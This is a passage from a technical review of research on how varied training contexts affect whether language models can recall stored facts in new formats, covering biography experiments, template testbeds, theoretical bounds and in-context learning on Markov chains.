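Training contexts can also vary in format, as when a model sees questions as well as biographies. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) compared two-stage training, where a model learns all the biographies and then practises questions, with mixed training, where it learns both in random order. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama, Pythia and Qwen models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 invented people. Each person had one biography in a fixed order, and the practice questions covered half of the people.

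Models given mixed training were more than 38 percentage points more accurate on questions about the other half than models trained in two stages. Both groups had learned the biographies and the practice questions well. For Llama, the batch sizes and update counts imply about 320,000 training examples with the two-stage method and 338,000 with the mixed one, so the amount of training does not explain the gap. The order of the material is therefore the likely cause. The researchers then looked inside the models for the reason.

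They compared the vector that a model computes from a biography, just before it states an attribute, with the vector it computes from a question about the same attribute. They took both from a late layer, just before the answer becomes readable. Some of the difference between the two vectors reflects only the format, so they kept only the directions relevant to the answer. The similarity is then

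C = (q · b) / (‖q‖ ‖b‖),

where q and b are the remaining parts of the question vector and the biography vector. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhang and colleagues call this representation consistency.

A threshold on this measure separated successful recall from failures fairly clearly. For people's jobs, 76% of cases lay above the threshold after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. However, the measure was partly designed to distinguish the two outcomes, because when the researchers chose which directions to keep, they favoured those in which the difference between the two vectors was varied when recall failed and uniform when it succeeded. The 76% and 20% may therefore largely restate the difference in accuracy.

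Another test used a single linear readout, trained on question vectors, to predict the answer from both kinds of vector. The share of stored facts lost between biography and question is

(A_b − A_q) / A_b,

where A_b and A_q are the readout's accuracies on biography vectors and question vectors. If it reads 90% of jobs from biographies and 30% from questions, two thirds of the stored facts are lost. The loss was high after two-stage training and low after mixed training.

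Zhang and colleagues call this causal evidence that inconsistent vectors make recall fail. Keeping the readout fixed locates the problem before the readout if a linear readout is a fair model of how the answer emerges, which they list as an assumption. But they did not change the consistency of the vectors and measure the effect on recall. The biography also supplies earlier attributes that the question lacks, so the model may just have more information to use. A more direct test would be to insert the biography vector while the model processes a question and check whether the right answer appears.

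Their analysis of the input supports this simpler account. They froze the models and trained classifiers to predict an attribute from either the full preceding biography or only the person's name and the words for the relation. After mixed training, classifiers given the shorter input were 81.6% as accurate on jobs as those given the full biography, but after two-stage training they were only 47.8% as accurate. The model trained in two stages depended more on the rest of the biography, much like the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on unvaried text.

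In both cases, classifiers did much worse when they received only the name, without the words for the relation. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes needed only the name when the biographies varied. These results are compatible because Allen-Zhu and Li also adjusted the embedding layer for each attribute, which could have signaled which attribute to retrieve.

### Whether aligned gradients explain the difference

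To explain how consistent vectors arise, Zhang and colleagues looked at gradients during training. A gradient measures how a small change in a vector would affect the loss, and so determines the direction in which training pushes the vector. At successive checkpoints, they compared the gradient from a person's biography with the gradient from a question about the same person. They used people whose questions were not in the training data.

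After mixed training, the two gradients were closely aligned for correctly recalled facts, with a similarity of about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout. During the first stage of two-stage training, they diverged sharply. Their similarity rose when training on questions began but stayed below 0.7. The researchers conclude that mixed training pushes both vectors towards the same target, while two-stage training creates a separate target for each format.

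This evidence is correlational, and recall could also cause the gradients to align. The biography and the question have the same right answer, so their gradients near the output differ mainly because the model predicts different wrong answers for each. A model that already treats the two formats alike will make similar predictions for both and have similar gradients. To show that alignment causes recall, an experiment would have to change gradient alignment without changing the order of the material.

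The researchers identified weights that both the biographies and the questions had strongly influenced, reset them to their values before fine-tuning, and searched for the best set of remaining weights for recall. In the Llama model with mixed training, these shared weights made up about 9% of the weights relevant to recall but accounted for more than 59% of recall performance. This shows that the shared weights matter, though the researchers identified them from just 20 people. Mixed training also produced more shared weights (0.47 million versus 0.38 million), but this difference is modest compared with the gap in recall.

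### Where the accounts agree

A model trained on unvaried biographies relies on earlier attributes to produce the answer, and a model trained on unvaried text in the artificial language relies on the template. A new context lacks these cues. Varied training makes the model rely more on the person and the relation. The evidence for this is strong because it comes from different models and methods, and because the researchers controlled the training text.

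They agree less on which parts of the model are responsible. Zucchet and colleagues emphasise attention, while Behnia and colleagues emphasise the embedding and unembedding layers. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because in the artificial language, good attention patterns worked almost as well as good embeddings when either was combined with a good unembedding layer. Factual accuracy was 83.5% with the attention patterns and 88.8% with the embeddings. Zucchet and colleagues did not replace the unembedding layer, so their experiment did not test whether that layer also limits recall in the biographies.

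The artificial language may also exaggerate the embedding layer's importance, because a real name usually takes several tokens, which later layers have to combine before the model can look up anything about the person.

The biography experiments also limit what aligned gradients can explain. Two-stage training worked well for Allen-Zhu and Li when the biographies were reworded and shuffled. So mixed training is one way to make a model store facts under the person's name, but varied statements can also do this before the model has seen any questions. Zhang and colleagues used only one fixed-order biography per person, so they did not test whether varied biographies would produce consistent vectors in two-stage training too.

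## Why does training on few contexts miss a solution that would generalise?

Behnia and colleagues argue that the model fails at low diversity because training misses good solutions that the model could represent. They base this argument on splitting the loss into two parts.

### What the training loss leaves open

Let ℓₙₖ(θ) be the average next-token loss of a model with weights θ on sequences that combine template n with fact k. The sum over all templates and facts has two parts:

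L_total(θ) = L_seen(θ) + L_unseen(θ).

L_seen adds up the losses for the pairs that occur in training, and L_unseen adds up the rest. Training lowers only L_seen.

Suppose weights θ* give the lowest possible loss on every pair, which is above zero because the filler is random. They then also give the lowest possible L_seen, whichever pairs the experimenter withheld, so θ* solves the training problem at every DIV. The transformers in the testbed can represent such a solution, because training finds one at higher diversity. At low diversity, training finds other weights, which do just as well on seen pairs but badly on withheld pairs.

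This argument holds for recall, because each source has the same target in every template. It is less exact for the rest of the sequence, because the template can help predict the source. Behnia and colleagues do not calculate how much this can help, but the limit follows from DIV. At a DIV of 0.1, only about ten facts occur with each template. A model that has learned these pairings can narrow the source down from 100 candidates to about ten, which lowers its loss by up to log 10, or about 2.3, per sequence. The maximum reduction is log(1/DIV) in general, so it is only about 0.1 at a DIV of 0.9. A model that treats all pairs as equally likely does not get this reduction, so training at low diversity favours learning which facts go with which templates.

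Training does not reward the failure of recall, because a model can get this reward at the source slot and still give the right target in unseen pairs. It does partly reward the loss of grammar, because where the filler varies, the same pairings also reward the shortcut described earlier, in which the model predicts the filler from the source token. This fits the experiments, where with varied filler and a DIV below 0.3, the model's filler predictions for unseen pairs drifted away from the true statistics as training went on.

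### The smallest case that fails

To make the recall failure easier to analyse, Behnia and colleagues simplified the testbed to N templates, N facts and sequences of 2N tokens, with filler drawn uniformly from three tokens. Template n has its source at position n and its target at position n + N. With three templates, the source and target are at positions 1 and 4, 2 and 5, or 3 and 6.

A model can get every case right by learning to put the source's partner three places after the source. But if Talbot has only ever appeared at position 1, the model can also learn the narrower rule that Talbot at position 1 means Aarhus at position 4. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but the narrower one doesn't apply when Talbot appears at position 2.

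All the models reached 100% accuracy on seen pairs, both with the lowest possible diversity (one template per fact) and with the highest (N − 1 templates per fact). Low diversity made the one-layer model fail on unseen pairs. Using four layers helped when there were three templates in total, but not when there were five.

Behnia and colleagues leave two explanations open. With more diverse training contexts, solutions that don't generalise might no longer minimise the training loss. Or they might still minimise it, but the loss surface might change so that training more easily reaches solutions that do generalise.

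The removal explanation cannot hold for a model with unlimited capacity, because such a model could store each seen pair as a separate entry in a table. The table would fit the training data at any DIV below 1 but would not cover unseen pairs. Removal could happen only in a model too small to hold the table, so larger models, which have room for longer tables, should need more diversity. In the three-template case, however, the larger model did better at low diversity. This favours the other explanation, though extra layers also change how training proceeds.

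### Connected templates are not enough

Low diversity may also leave the templates isolated from one another. If the Talbot fact occurs in templates 2 and 5, the training data contains some evidence that a source has the same target in both, but there is no such evidence when each fact occurs in only one template.

Behnia and colleagues do not test this idea, but their design supplies the numbers for a calculation. At a DIV of 0.2, each of the 100 facts occurs in two of the ten templates and so links them. A given fact misses a given template with probability 0.8. The chance that all 100 facts miss it is

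0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

At a DIV of 0.2, the chance that at least one of the ten templates shares no fact with any other is about 2 in a billion. The chance that the templates split into larger groups with no fact in common is even smaller. In practice, shared facts therefore connect all ten templates at 0.2, whereas no two templates share a fact at 0.1. Yet recall in unseen pairs still has severe errors at 0.2 when the positions vary.

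There may be too few shared facts linking the templates. At a DIV of 0.2, two templates share 2.2 facts on average, and about one pair in ten shares none. The average rises to 6.7 at a DIV of 0.3, 22 at 0.5 and 80 at 0.9. But no fixed minimum number of shared facts can apply in every setting, because in the three-template case at high diversity, two templates share only one fact on average and the model recalls everything.

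### A proof for a related task

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that diversity can determine which of two solutions a model learns when both fit the training data. Their task, however, involves no stored facts. A special trigger token appears twice in a sequence, and after the second trigger the model must predict the token that followed the first.

In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the two triggers. The answer therefore always lies halfway through the sequence, and a model can copy from that position without looking for the trigger. It can also search for the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, a mechanism called an induction head. Both methods reach 100% accuracy in training, but only the search still works when the two numbers differ.

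Which method the model learns depends on how varied ℓ is. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, the relevant measure is

ρ = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ).

The value of ρ is 1 if every sequence has the same gap, and about 0.14 if the gaps are spread evenly from 10 to 19. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model learns to search if ρ is below one threshold and fails on some test sequences if ρ is above another. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible trigger tokens.

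The proof follows the first steps of gradient descent. Each sequence strengthens two associations in the attention layer, one between the positions of the trigger's second occurrence and the answer, and one between the trigger's two occurrences. Sequences with different gaps strengthen different positional associations, but they all strengthen the association for whichever trigger they contain. Varied gaps therefore weaken the shortcut relative to the search. More triggers weaken the search relative to the shortcut, because the association that the search uses is spread over more tokens.

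The shortcut fits the training data however varied the gaps are, so diversity only changes which solution training reaches, much as in Behnia and colleagues' second explanation. If facts behaved like triggers, a model with more facts to learn would need more varied positions. That would fit the finding that two templates per fact were enough with three facts but too few with the 100 facts in the main testbed. But the proof covers a one-layer model that takes a single large step on each of two weight matrices, and the answer is always in the prompt. It therefore cannot show that the same process governs facts stored in the weights.

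### A theorem about facts with several wordings

Xu and Chen do model stored facts and let the number of wordings vary. The error bound given earlier is part of their theorem.

Each training sentence has five tokens: a context token, an ending token, a subject, a relation phrase and an answer. A sentence about Talbot would be

[context] [end] [Mira Talbot] [hails from] [Aarhus].

All the phrases mean the same thing, like "hails from" and "was born in". As before, frequent facts appear with K phrases from a pool of R, and rare facts appear with only one. The model learns to predict the ending token from the context, the phrase from the subject, and the answer from the subject and phrase together. A question is the subject followed by a format token, which stands for the question's wording.

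The model has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Attention produces a vector x from the tokens so far, and the feed-forward layer gives each possible next token i the score

(λ/m) Σₗ max(0, wᵢₗ · x),

where wᵢₗ are trained weights, m is the number of neurons for each output token and λ is a fixed scale.

The context token matters because its vector is much longer than the others and outweighs them unless attention filters it. A model whose attention weighted all tokens equally could learn the facts and answer the questions when the sentences had no context or ending tokens, but it failed when they did. A model with attention but no feed-forward layer could not learn even the shorter sentences.

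Xu and Chen prove that attention learns to ignore the context token, while the feed-forward layer learns the phrases and answers. After this training, the model cannot yet answer questions. In training, a phrase always came directly after the subject, so when the model receives "Mira Talbot" and the format token, it tends to produce "hails from". The answer, "Aarhus", also has a positive score, because training made its weights respond to Talbot's name, but the phrase can score higher.

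Fine-tuning lowers the scores of relation phrases whenever the format token is present. Since all questions share that token, fine-tuning on one person whose birthplace was stated with "hails from" also lowers that phrase's score for everyone else. A phrase that appeared in none of the facts used for fine-tuning keeps its high score and still prevents the model from giving the answer. Xu and Chen call this a stylised form of hallucination, although in the proof the model produces a relation phrase rather than a false birthplace.

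With n practised facts, the theorem has three parts, which hold with high probability under the paper's conditions:

1. Training on statements brings the loss close to the lowest value that the data allow.
2. If n is at least a constant times R, the error rate on facts outside the practice set is at most R · exp(−nK² / 2R²).
3. If nK/R is below a certain constant, the error rate stays above a positive constant, so the model may have stored facts that it cannot give in answer to questions.

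The second part of the theorem also applies to low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change, but only when n is at least a constant times mR². This condition is probably far stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 30 phrases, full and low-rank fine-tuning both reached 38% accuracy with 10 practice questions, 91% with 20 and 100% with 40.

### The number of wordings or their share

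In the exponential, K appears only as K/R, the share of the pool's phrases that each frequent fact has appeared with. The condition for failure also depends on this share. The number of phrases in the pool, R, also has a separate effect because it multiplies the bound and sets the minimum amount of practice.

With 2,000 practised facts, the bound is about 0.2% for five phrases out of 50 and 0.9% for 20 out of 200. For five out of 200 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that a fixed number of phrases is enough for a pool of any size. But practising more facts can make up for using a small share of the phrases. With five out of 200, about 36,000 practised facts would bring the bound back to 0.2%.

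The squared K is probably a product of the proof. The bound limits the chance that some phrase occurs with fewer than half the expected number of practised facts. The Chernoff bound, a standard result about such counts that Xu and Chen do not use here, limits the same chance to

R · exp(−nK / 8R).

This version is the tighter of the two whenever K is less than a quarter of R. It implies that going from one wording to five reduces the practice needed by a factor of five, not the 25 that the published formula gives. The relevant quantity is then nK/R, the average number of practised facts per phrase, which also appears in the theorem's condition for failure.

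### Tests of the theorem and what it leaves out

Xu and Chen tested the predictions on their simplified model and on a standard 12-layer GPT-2 without positional information, using the five-token sentences. In both models, accuracy on unpractised facts rose with K and with the number of practice questions, and fell as the pool grew. The film experiment described earlier showed the same effects of K and practice.

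These experiments support the direction of each effect but do not isolate diversity. Each extra wording adds another sentence about the fact, so exposure grows with K, whereas Behnia and colleagues held exposure constant. In the five-token experiments, Xu and Chen also chose the number of fine-tuning steps that gave the best generalisation. This choice matters because longer fine-tuning can tie answers to the format token and reduce accuracy on other facts.

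A test on the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B is weaker evidence. After fine-tuning on questions about the capitals of places with many Wikipedia page views, the model answered 26.4% of test questions exactly, compared with 20.9% after fine-tuning on less popular places. Popular places probably appear in more wordings, but they also appear more often.

The theorem's assumptions exclude much of what made recall fail in the other experiments. The simplified model has no information about position, so it cannot represent the structure in which recall failed most severely in the testbed. Its sentences each contain only one fact, which excludes the shortcut found in the biographies. Every subject, phrase and answer is a single token, and the tokens' vectors are orthogonal to one another. Xu and Chen keep these vectors and the output layer fixed, but the experiments that replaced parts of a model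 traced much of the recall failure to the embedding and unembedding layers.

Variety also has a different effect in the theorem than in the biographies. In the theorem, the first stage of training links every fact to its subject, even if the fact has only one wording. Extra wordings help because practice then covers more phrases. In the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found, using probes, that variety changed how the model stored the facts before it had practised any questions.

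### Theories of how transformers store facts

Most theories of fact storage address how many facts a transformer can hold and whether training can find the weights that hold them. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that a model with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its parameter count. It uses the design mentioned earlier, which surrounds each fact with random noise. Every fact can therefore occur in every kind of context, so there are no withheld combinations of fact and context to test.

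*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) and *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) extend this work by analysing how many pairs of vectors a single matrix can store. A d × d matrix reaches its limit when d² is of the order of p log p, where p is the number of pairs. These models contain no surrounding text, so context diversity is not a variable in either study.

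In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) use sequences that contain only a subject, one or more relations and an answer. They prove that each subject's embedding can hold all of that subject's attributes, while a small feed-forward layer selects the one that matches the relation. In their experiments, the same frozen feed-forward layer worked for entirely new facts once they had set the subject embeddings to match. Such a selector is roughly what a model needs to recall facts in new contexts, but they do not test whether a model would still learn it if each fact always appeared in its own fixed context.

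In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) prove that fine-tuning can teach attention to infer a relation from examples in the prompt and retrieve the matching answer. They assume that the feed-forward layer already contains the facts, so their theory does not cover the stage at which varied text would affect how facts are stored.

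*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) builds feed-forward layers that store given facts and places them inside transformers. For the same number of parameters, the transformers stored roughly two to eight times as many facts when judged by accuracy on the training data as they did under a stricter criterion. A likely reason is that the attention layer helped to store the particular set of facts instead of just using the feed-forward layer. So a model's accuracy on its training data can overstate how much of its knowledge is in a separate, reusable store.

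Of the 2026 theories, *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, by Vural, Bietti and colleagues, comes closest to addressing varied contexts. The model receives a sequence of random tokens, one of them marked, and must learn which label belongs to the marked token. More training examples, longer embedding vectors and a wider feed-forward layer make the task easier, while a larger vocabulary and longer sequences make it harder. These factors multiply, so more examples or more parameters can compensate for longer sequences.

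Each example surrounds the marked token with fresh random filler, so in a larger training set each fact appears both in more contexts and more often. The theory gives no way to separate these two effects. A theory of the testbed would have to hold exposure constant while restricting which facts occur with which templates. Behnia and colleagues suggest the 2024 theory as a possible starting point, but it would also have to cover models that generate a whole sequence instead of only the target.

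## How does this differ from memorising patterns that appear in the prompt?

Suppose a model receives 200 tokens of filler from a Markov chain that was not in its training data. The model can estimate the chain's transition probabilities by counting how often each token follows another in the prompt, then use them to continue the sequence. Counting does not help with the prompt "Mira Talbot is a native of", because the answer is not in the prompt and has to come from the model's weights.

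In-context learning means using information in the prompt to do a task, without any change to the weights. Experiments on it also vary the diversity of the training data and contrast memorisation with generalisation, so their results are easy to confuse with results about fact recall. In those experiments, however, memorisation is the problem, because a model that has memorised its training chains can fail on a new one. A fact such as a birthplace has to be memorised, and what matters is whether the model can retrieve it outside the contexts in which it learned it.

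In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) use "recall" differently, to mean resuming a sequence that appeared earlier in the same prompt. They label the sequences and reassign the labels in every prompt, so the weights cannot store which label goes with which sequence.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. They varied the number of chains, K, by doubling it from 8 up to 1,024. K is the task diversity, or the number of different rules in the training data. Each chain had ten possible tokens and its own randomly drawn transition matrix. The matrices stayed the same for a million training steps, but every training sequence was new and had at most 256 tokens.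 They then tested the models on chains outside the training set.

They compared each model's predictions with four ideal strategies:

| Strategy | What it takes from the prompt | What it predicts from |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each token occurs | Those frequencies |
| 2-Gen | How often each token follows each other token | Those pair frequencies |
| 1-Mem | How often each token occurs, to identify the training chain | The stored matrix of that chain |
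| 2-Mem | How often each token follows each other token, to identify the training chain | The stored matrix of that chain |

The best strategy for an unfamiliar chain is 2-Gen. If the current token is x, it gives the next token y the probability

p(y | x) = (m + 1) / (n + 10),

where n is the number of times x has already been followed by another token and m is the number of times that token was y. If y followed x in 11 of 20 cases, the estimate is 12/30, or 0.4. The simpler 1-Gen ignores the current token. If y made up 29 of the 190 tokens so far, 1-Gen gives it a probability of 30/200, or 0.15, whatever came just before.

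The memorising strategies use the prompt only to work out which training chain produced it. In 2-Mem, the prediction is

p(y | x) = Σₖ P(chain k | prompt) · Tₖ(y | x),

where Tₖ is the stored matrix of chain k. A chain counts as more probable if its matrix gives a higher probability to the transitions in the prompt. Such a model has memorised rules, not text, because it practically never sees the same sequence twice.

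Identifying a known chain takes much less evidence than estimating a new one. With 128 training chains, 2-Mem, which identifies known chains, comes close to its best performance after about 100 tokens, while 2-Gen, which estimates new ones, needs about 10,000 to match it. Since the training sequences have at most 256 tokens, a model that already generalises can still lower its training loss by memorising the chains.

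### Two thresholds

Research on task diversity began with regression problems, in which a prompt gives examples of a numerical rule. According to *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on few tasks could only memorise them, and that general in-context learning appeared above a threshold number of tasks. Park and colleagues later described the four strategies for Markov chains. Researchers still disagreed about what sets the threshold. Some results suggested that it depends on whether a model learns to memorise or generalise faster, while others suggested that it depends on how many tasks a model can store.

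Gibson and colleagues find evidence for both, at different levels of diversity. Nearly all their models started with 1-Gen, and their later development depended on the number of chains:

| Training chains | Development after 1-Gen | Prediction of new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem | Poor |
| About 94 to 7,000 | A sudden switch to 2-Gen, later 2-Mem | Good for a time, then worse |
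| More than about 7,000 (estimated) | A sudden switch to 2-Gen | Good from then on |

The lower threshold depends on whether the mechanism for 2-Gen or the one for memorising develops first. The mechanism for 2-Gen takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer when there are more of them. Once either mechanism predicts well, little error remains to train the other.

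Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of attention to the preceding token, which 2-Gen needs, roughly doubled the threshold without any change to the model's architecture. Speeding up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was seeing raised the threshold about tenfold. Chance also matters near the threshold. In 64 runs that each used 94 chains and differed only in random seed, some models soon generalised, while others still had not after 50,000 steps.

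Between the two thresholds, generalisation is temporary. The model first learns to predict new chains by counting, then gradually memorises the training chains and gets worse at new ones. Memorisation takes longer with more training chains, with the delay growing approximately as (K₂ − K)⁻², where K is the number of chains and K₂ is the upper threshold. Fitting this formula to the data puts K₂ at about 7,000. Another estimate uses the share of chains that the model eventually memorises, which falls steadily beyond 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, since the main series of runs stopped at 1,024 chains.

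The upper threshold probably reflects the network's limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising mechanism, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the stored probabilities lowered the threshold about tenfold. The figure of 7,000 therefore applies to this small network, and a larger one could probably memorise many more chains.

Like factual recall, the memorising mechanism uses the context to select something stored in the model's weights. The model averages information about neighbouring tokens across the prompt into one vector, which identifies the chain. A later feed-forward layer combines this vector with the current token to retrieve the stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced the vector with one from a different chain's sequence, the model made predictions for that chain.

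### Comparison with solvable models

Simpler models let researchers calculate how training proceeds. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* uses documents drawn from a mixture of topics and measures task diversity by the number of topics. Above a threshold number of topics, the in-context solution appears first and is later replaced by a specialised one. The in-context solution lasts longer when there are more topics. This matches the temporary generalisation in the Markov chains.

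Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, return to regression. Each prompt contains example inputs xᵢ with their outputs yᵢ = w · xᵢ and a new input x whose output the model must predict. The hidden vector w differs between prompts. For a model with one simplified attention layer, the prediction is

ŷ = wᵀ Σ (A + w bᵀ) x,

where A and b contain the trained weights and Σ is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples. The inputs have D dimensions and are scaled so that, with many examples, Σ approaches the identity matrix divided by D. Setting A to D times the identity matrix and b to zero then gives the right answer for every w. A good solution therefore exists however few prompts the training data contains, just as a solution that recalls every fact in every template exists at every DIV.

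Training does not always find a solution that works on new prompts. With ten-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per prompt, training on only ten prompts brought the training loss close to zero while the loss on new prompts rose. The weights started at zero, so the untrained model always answered zero, and training made it worse than that on new prompts. With 100 training prompts, the loss on new prompts fell steadily. If b is fixed at zero and nothing penalises large weights, the model has 100 weights to set, and ten prompts leave 90 directions in weight space undetermined.

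Neither run shows temporary generalisation. Each training prompt has its own w, so adding tasks also adds data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Gibson and colleagues avoid this problem by generating new sequences from each chain throughout training. Bai and Huang note that the change from memorising to generalising is not a phase transition in the strict physical sense, because they study models and datasets of finite size.

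### Why the thresholds do not apply to facts

| | Markov chains | Facts in templates |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers count | Rules in the training data | Templates in which each fact appears |
| What is new in the test | The rule itself | The combination of a known fact and a known template |
| Where the answer comes from | The prompt | The weights |
| Effect of memorising | Can cause failure on new rules | Necessary, but not always enough |
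| Effect of longer training | Can end generalisation | Improves recall at high diversity |

The threshold of about 94 chains can't be used to estimate how many wordings a fact needs. Behnia and colleagues' artificial language combines facts with Markov chains, and the two kinds of diversity vary separately in it. Raising DIV doesn't change task diversity, because the filler still comes from the same one or ten chains.

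The tests in that language also never include a new chain. A model could memorise all ten chains and still continue the filler perfectly in every unseen pair, as long as it identified the chain from the filler and not from the fact. The model may well have memorised them, because ten chains is far below the lower threshold that Gibson and colleagues found, although they used chains with ten tokens instead of three and a different architecture.

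Longer training has different effects in the two cases because different changes to the model lower the training loss. A model that predicts Markov chains by counting can lower its loss by memorising the chains. But a model that already gives the right target in every template cannot improve its predictions at the target slot by tying facts to particular templates. This may be why recall at high diversity kept improving with training.

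The filler at low diversity is an exception because the source token helps predict which chain comes next. The model's continuations in unseen pairs got worse there as training went on. Recall can also decline if the training data changes. It declined when Behnia and colleagues continued training a successful model at a DIV of 0.1.

"Diversity" also has more than one meaning in research on in-context learning. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that some studies count individual tasks while others count classes of tasks. They propose a measure based on how little the tasks overlap mathematically. By this measure, greater diversity shortens the plateau before in-context learning begins, whereas greater context diversity slowed the early learning of facts in the artificial language.

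### Inferring which fact is wanted

Some prompts require a model both to infer a pattern and to recall a fact, which Vasudeva and colleagues call contextual recall. An example is the earlier list of landmarks and countries that ends with the Parthenon alone. After pretraining, their model had learned the facts but almost always failed to complete such lists.

Fine-tuning on some of the subjects solved the problem for the rest. The researchers fine-tuned the model on lists of 16 examples about 128 of its 256 subjects, for a tenth as many steps as pretraining. The model could then complete lists that ended with one of the other 128 subjects. Fine-tuning had given it no answers for these subjects, so it must have learned a new way to reach facts it had already stored.

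The fine-tuning format did not have to match the test format. In another version, the fine-tuning lists had one to five tokens of filler between each subject and its attribute. This filler was too short to indicate the type of attribute reliably, so the model had to infer the type from the examples. After this fine-tuning, the model also succeeded on lists without filler, and it needed about as many fine-tuning subjects as when it had trained on those lists.

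To explain how this works, Vasudeva and colleagues construct a one-layer model with attention but no feed-forward layers. One attention head finds all attributes of the right type, and another rules out those that do not belong to the subject. Together they give each possible answer u the score

score(u) = [u has the right type] + [u belongs to the subject] − 1,

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. After "Parthenon", the score is 1 for Greece, 0 for Italy, 0 for the year the Parthenon was built and −1 for the year the Colosseum was built. In pretraining, the first head learns the type from a word such as "country". Fine-tuning makes it infer the type from the answers in the examples, while the links between subjects and attributes stay the same. The heads of a trained model took on these roles, though other random seeds could produce a different mechanism.

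In this construction, the model must have seen "Italy" in a fine-tuning list to treat it as a sign that the list is about countries. In the one-layer experiments, 256 subjects share 32 values for each type of attribute, an average of eight subjects per value. If fine-tuning uses a random half of the subjects, the chance that it misses all eight subjects with a given value is below 0.4%. When the researchers fine-tuned on only 32 or 64 subjects, accuracy on the remaining subjects rose with the number of different values in the lists.

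Perfect recall after pretraining did not guarantee good performance on new subjects after fine-tuning. One-layer models pretrained on 256 and 2,048 subjects both recalled their facts perfectly, but the model pretrained on 2,048 did worse on new subjects after the same fine-tuning. Its attention heads had separated the subject from the type of attribute less cleanly. In the two-layer model, pretraining on more subjects improved the final result, so the number of subjects alone does not explain the difference.

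The pretraining data probably made the facts easy to retrieve. Each sequence gives several attributes of one subject in random order and repeats the subject's name before each one. This is much like the shuffled biographies with full names that worked well for Allen-Zhu and Li. But each type of attribute always comes with filler from the same Markov chain, and Vasudeva and colleagues did not test whether several kinds of filler per attribute would help the model with lists before fine-tuning.

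There is also evidence from pretrained models that a request can be partly separate from the fact it retrieves. Jang and colleagues restored failed retrieval by inserting an internal state the model had produced for another prompt. In Pythia-410M, accuracy was 96.3% when the state came from a request for the same fact and 95.1% when it came from a request for a different fact. States from questions about currencies and populations worked almost as well. However, these results are from an early layer, where much of the effect came from the last word of the request. Two layers later, a state restored retrieval well only if the prompt it came from named an entity.

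### When the examples themselves require recall

In the lists of Vasudeva and colleagues, no value belongs to two types of attribute, so the model can identify the type wanted from the answers alone. Huang and colleagues remove this clue in a task they call in-context factual recall. Suppose Talbot was born in Aarhus and works in Porto, while Pereira was born in Porto and works in Aarhus. The correct completion of "Talbot, Aarhus. Pereira, Porto. Brandt," is Brandt's birthplace, but the same two cities could also appear in a list of workplaces. The model has to use stored facts about Talbot and Pereira to identify the relation before it can look up Brandt's birthplace.

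Attending equally to both names and both cities is not enough, because the model then registers which people and cities appear but not who goes with which. In the simplest case that Huang and colleagues analyse, the right relation leads the one with the cities swapped by an amount proportional to

(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄),

where v₁ and v₂ are the attention weights on Talbot and Aarhus, and v₃ and v₄ are those on Pereira and Porto. If every weight is 0.25, the product is zero and the model cannot tell the relations apart. If the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the right relation wins. Training first brings the model close to the undecided state. A small random change then breaks the tie, and the model learns to attend more to one example than to the other.

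Learning this takes very few fine-tuning sequences. In the proof, the number required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. In experiments, eight sequences were often enough for the model to identify the relation accurately, and once it had done so, it always retrieved the right answer.

The small number depends on favourable conditions. Fine-tuning supplies the correct relation as an intermediate step, and without this help the simplified model cannot exceed an accuracy of one third. The proof also uses a ready-made feed-forward layer that, given any two of a fact's subject, relation and answer, returns the third. The same attention pattern appeared when the researchers trained this layer instead of building it, but they trained it on pairs of these parts with no surrounding text, so it learned the facts without any template.

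## Does varied text matter when a pretrained model is taught new facts?

Most models in the earlier experiments started from random weights and were trained only on text that researchers had created. A pretrained model has already been trained on text about many people and places in many wordings, and a chat model has also been trained to answer questions, so these models may need less variety to recall a new fact. An experiment from July 2026 suggests that this is true for simple questions, but that variety still helps the model use the fact.

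### Two fixed formats or 24 examples

O'Neill and colleagues, who made up the metal Zorvathine, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on facts from a set of 247. Most of these facts contradict common knowledge, so the models could rarely guess them. Without fine-tuning, the smaller model answered 4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 91% when the prompt contained the fact.

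In one condition, the model trained on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 different examples, including rewordings of the fact, questions with answers, short scenarios showing the fact's consequences, and contrasts with the ordinary rule. Both conditions used 24 training steps with one example per step, so the number of exposures was the same.

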